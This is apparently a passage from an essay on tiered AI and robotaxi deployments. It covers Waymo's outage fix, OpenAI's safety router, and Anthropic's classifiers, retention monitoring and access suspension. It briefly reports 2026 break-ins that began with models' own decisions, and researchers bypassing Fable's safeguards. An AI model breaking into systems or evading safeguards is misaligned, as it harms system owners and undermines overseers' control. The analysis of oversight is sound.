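
Waymo's main remedy was to change when the cars request help. A software update now tells every car about a regional power outage, so that it can cross intersections with dark signals "more decisively". This in effect answers one question for every car, since the outage explains all the dark signals at once. If the update cut requests to a quarter in the made-up example, the cars would send about 42 a minute and hardly ever wait. However, fewer requests could also give agents fewer chances to catch mistakes. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car would be wrong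 to treat one of those as a four-way stop.

Waymo has since had other problems. On July 4, 2026, cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). By August the company was operating in 15 US cities, where its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). On November 18, a storm flooded streets around San Francisco, and several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through the water (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The charging and flooding failures don't show whether the new software would cope with another large blackout.

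Waymo prepared differently for the storm. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at about 11 a.m. With fewer cars on the road, fewer can get stuck or need help at the same time. Reducing the fleet beforehand works only for surges that an operator can foresee, such as those caused by a storm rather than a substation fire.

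Waymo's upper tier is made up of people, so its shortage of capacity applies only partly to AI. An operator with spare computing power can start more copies of a general model in minutes, but Waymo can't hire and train agents during a blackout. The other cause of the backlog, that questions increase with fleet size, applies fully. A rule that produces a manageable number of questions from a small fleet produces ten times as many from a fleet ten times the size, even if the cars are no less certain.

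### OpenAI's router for sensitive conversations

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT gained a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, which spends longer on a problem before answering. At first, the router was meant to match the model to the difficulty of the question. Fortune (2025) reported that after an outcry from users, OpenAI quickly brought back an older model, GPT-4o, for paying customers and said it had fixed faults in the routing.

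In September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the router would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, links the change to incidents in which ChatGPT had validated users' delusions. OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit over a teenage boy who had died by suicide after months of conversations with the chatbot.

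A separate router selected which messages went to the reasoning model, so the fast model did not have to detect when a conversation was beyond it. Hospitals use the same principle when they let equipment alert the response team directly. The router assessed each message separately, so a conversation could move to the reasoning model for one reply and then return to the fast model.

Users objected strongly, especially those who had chosen GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Critics objected partly to having to ask. One user who investigated the routing complained in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that OpenAI was silently sending messages to an undocumented model without consent. OpenAI had announced the routing for cases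 such as acute distress, but The Decoder noted that Turley's statement extended it to sensitive and emotional topics in general.

Some false alarms were unavoidable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05 percent of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector that caught 90 percent of those and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would flag 450 of the right messages and about 10,000 others, or about 22 false alarms for each real one. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to catch enough real cases, so most of the people who notice a switch may not have needed it.

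OpenAI soon changed where these messages went:

| Date | What happened to sensitive messages |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The router sent them to a reasoning model |
| October 3, 2025 | The router began sending them to an updated fast model, GPT-5 Instant, unless the user had chosen a reasoning model |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for users of its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go |
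| May 2026 | OpenAI described new training and notes from earlier chats that help the default model respond with care |

The October change came within a week of the first complaints. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company made it because GPT-5 Instant now did as well as the reasoning model on these conversations and could respond faster. On a set of deliberately difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated graders found that the updated model behaved as intended 92 percent of the time, up from 27 percent for the version released in August. If these results hold in real use, the lower tier had improved enough to make escalation unnecessary. However, the results compare two models, not conversations with and without the router, so they don't show how much the routing had helped. The clinicians OpenAI consulted also agreed with each other on whether a reply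 was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Cost and speed seem to have driven the December change. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the router had raised the share of users who used reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent on the free plan, and from 7 to 24 percent on Plus. Answers from these models cost OpenAI more and could take minutes. An unnamed source said the delays had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. OpenAI said it made the change because users of the free and Go plans preferred the standard chat.

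For subscribers who kept the router, automatic switching gradually became optional, and since March 2026 it has been a setting in a menu. According to OpenAI, by the time of GPT-5.6 subscribers could set the amount of reasoning with a slider, and free users could press a "Think" button for harder questions. Users, rather than the router, therefore now largely decide when to escalate. This suits people who know that their question is hard, but it works less well for someone in distress, who may not recognize that they need a more careful answer.

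The upper tier can also get weaker while the routing stays the same. According to OpenAI's help pages, a company that gives its staff ChatGPT can have the automatic router use a cheaper model, Thinking mini, instead of the full reasoning model. In March 2026, OpenAI also began switching paying users to a smaller model once they had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In both cases the system still escalates hard questions, but to a less capable model, so an operator who counted only escalations would see no change.

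By May 2026, OpenAI was relying on the default model to handle sensitive conversations well. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one method, in which a specially trained model writes short notes about serious warning signs. ChatGPT can use these notes in later chats, where a request might otherwise look harmless. The notes pass information between conversations instead of between tiers, and like other summaries, they can be inaccurate. In OpenAI's tests, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy.

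### Anthropic's extra rules for its strongest models

Anthropic applies special rules to what it calls Covered Models, which are much more capable than earlier models and could do more damage if misused. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Automated systems check these models' prompts and answers for harmful content, and Anthropic keeps the records for at least 30 days because some misuse shows up only across many requests. For example, fifty questions about a company's software over a week might reveal a planned attack, even if any one of them could be innocent.

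This is an example of the closer oversight of more capable models that the tiered design requires. But its stated purpose is to catch customers who misuse a model, whereas the break-ins of 2026 began with the models' own decisions. Thirty days may also be too short. Anthropic took from January to August to find one of those break-ins in its own test records. Similar evidence in a customer's records could have been deleted by then, unless Anthropic had kept it for a safety investigation or to meet a legal duty.

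Anthropic has made exceptions for customers whose privacy rules don't allow it to hold their data. Eligible companies can temporarily use the Fable models for internal work without data retention. They are then supposed to move to a system that combines automated monitoring with records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic began introducing this system in the fall of 2026. Anthropic checks live requests in every case. The newsletter Claude Marketplaces reported that Microsoft had restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the retention rule, while selling the model to customers.

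Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so they differ in what they will do for a user and who may use them, rather than in skill. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved partners, at first for defending computer systems.

The safeguards include classifiers, small AI systems that check each request to Fable. If a classifier flags a request, Anthropic's apps by default send it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the main subjects that are flagged, including techniques for attacking computers and much of the biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. Flagged biology requests to Fable 5 and 5.1 currently go to Opus 5, and flagged requests about cyberattacks go to Opus 4.8.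 Unlike ChatGPT's router in 2025, the apps display a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Users can turn switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to make it less likely that a harmful one gets through. It warns that Fable 5 and 5.1 are not currently suitable for professional biology research.

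### Why danger can call for a weaker model

Difficulty is a reason to use a stronger model, as with Anthropic's advisor tool. When a request involves danger, the choice depends on whether a better answer would reduce the harm or increase it. OpenAI sent conversations with people in distress to a stronger model because a more careful answer is safer for them. Anthropic sends requests from people planning cyberattacks to a weaker model, since a better answer would make those people more dangerous.

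The difficulty is that honest and malicious people can ask the same question. Write *q* for the chance that the person asking means harm, *G* for what an honest person gains from having the stronger model instead of the weaker one, and *H* for the extra harm a malicious person could do with it. The stronger model is the better choice when

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *H*.

Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 means harm. If *H* is 100 times *G*, the stronger model should answer. If *H* is 10,000 times *G*, as it might be for a biological weapon, the weaker model should answer. But if checking who users are reduces the share who mean harm to 1 in 100,000, the stronger model should answer in that case too. This is the argument for giving Mythos to selected partners.

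The formula also implies that such a policy can hurt people with the hardest cases. Suppose a doctor at the clinic is treating a patient for a rare poisoning, and the narrow system correctly escalates a question about the toxin to Fable 5.1. Anthropic's classifiers often flag toxicology, so the question may go to Opus 5 instead. Opus 5 is still very capable, but the hardest case of the week would not have reached the most capable model. Sending the full record might make this more likely, because the classifiers also check files, search results and everything else the model reads.

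Developers who connect to Fable directly, such as a clinic building its own software, don't get automatic switching unless they set it up. Without it, a blocked request returns the web's standard success code, along with a stated reason for stopping. Software that checks only for error codes could treat the request as answered.

### Losing the top model for nearly three weeks

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that its other models were unaffected.

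The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including some from competitors, found the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

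There is little evidence of what happened to systems that depended on the suspended models. *US government suspends access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a news post by the marketing agency Delante, says that subscribers had to go back to Opus 4.8 and that developers had severe disruptions to their automated work. The models had been available for only three days, so few companies could have built much on them. A similar order against a model in use for a year would probably do far more damage.

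A power failure or a software fault can affect any tier, but a suspension ordered out of fear of a model's abilities is most likely to affect the most capable model, which in a tiered deployment is the general tier. In June, Anthropic's older models could stand in for that tier, but they would not help if an order covered the whole company.

### Which pressures loosen the rules

Companies changed these designs in response to load, cost and users, at very different speeds. Waymo rewrote its rule for dark traffic signals after a single day of heavy load. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within days after users complained, and Anthropic allowed exceptions to data retention because of customers' privacy rules. OpenAI ended automatic switching for most ChatGPT users after about four months because reasoning was expensive and slow.

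These pressures mostly favored fewer escalations or less oversight, as one would expect when needless escalations are easier to notice than missed ones. A needless escalation annoys a driver stuck behind a robotaxi, a user whose chatbot has changed its tone, or a manager who has to pay for the extra computing. A missed escalation often looks like an ordinary case, and nobody complains until somebody gets hurt. Pressure for more escalation or oversight came largely from courts and governments, after something had gone wrong. The lawsuit against OpenAI preceded its safety routing, and the export order led to Fable's stricter classifier. California regulators barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after a series of safety incidents (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026).

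Fewer escalations may still have been the right choice. Waymo's cars may not have needed the confirmations, and OpenAI's fast model may now handle distress as well as a reasoning model would. Checking this would require the rate of missed escalations before and after each change, which the companies' accounts of these changes don't include. Three prominent companies also can't represent the many deployments that get no news coverage, some of which may be far more stable.

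ChatGPT used one router both to choose models for hard questions and to protect people in distress. When OpenAI removed automatic switching from its cheaper plans, including the free one, mostly for reasons related to hard questions, users of those plans lost the protection too. OpenAI judged that its new default model made up for the loss. Other designers can avoid this mistake by keeping the two functions separate. In a clinic, a manager could then turn off an expensive feature for difficult questions without also turning off the one that detects when a patient is fainting.
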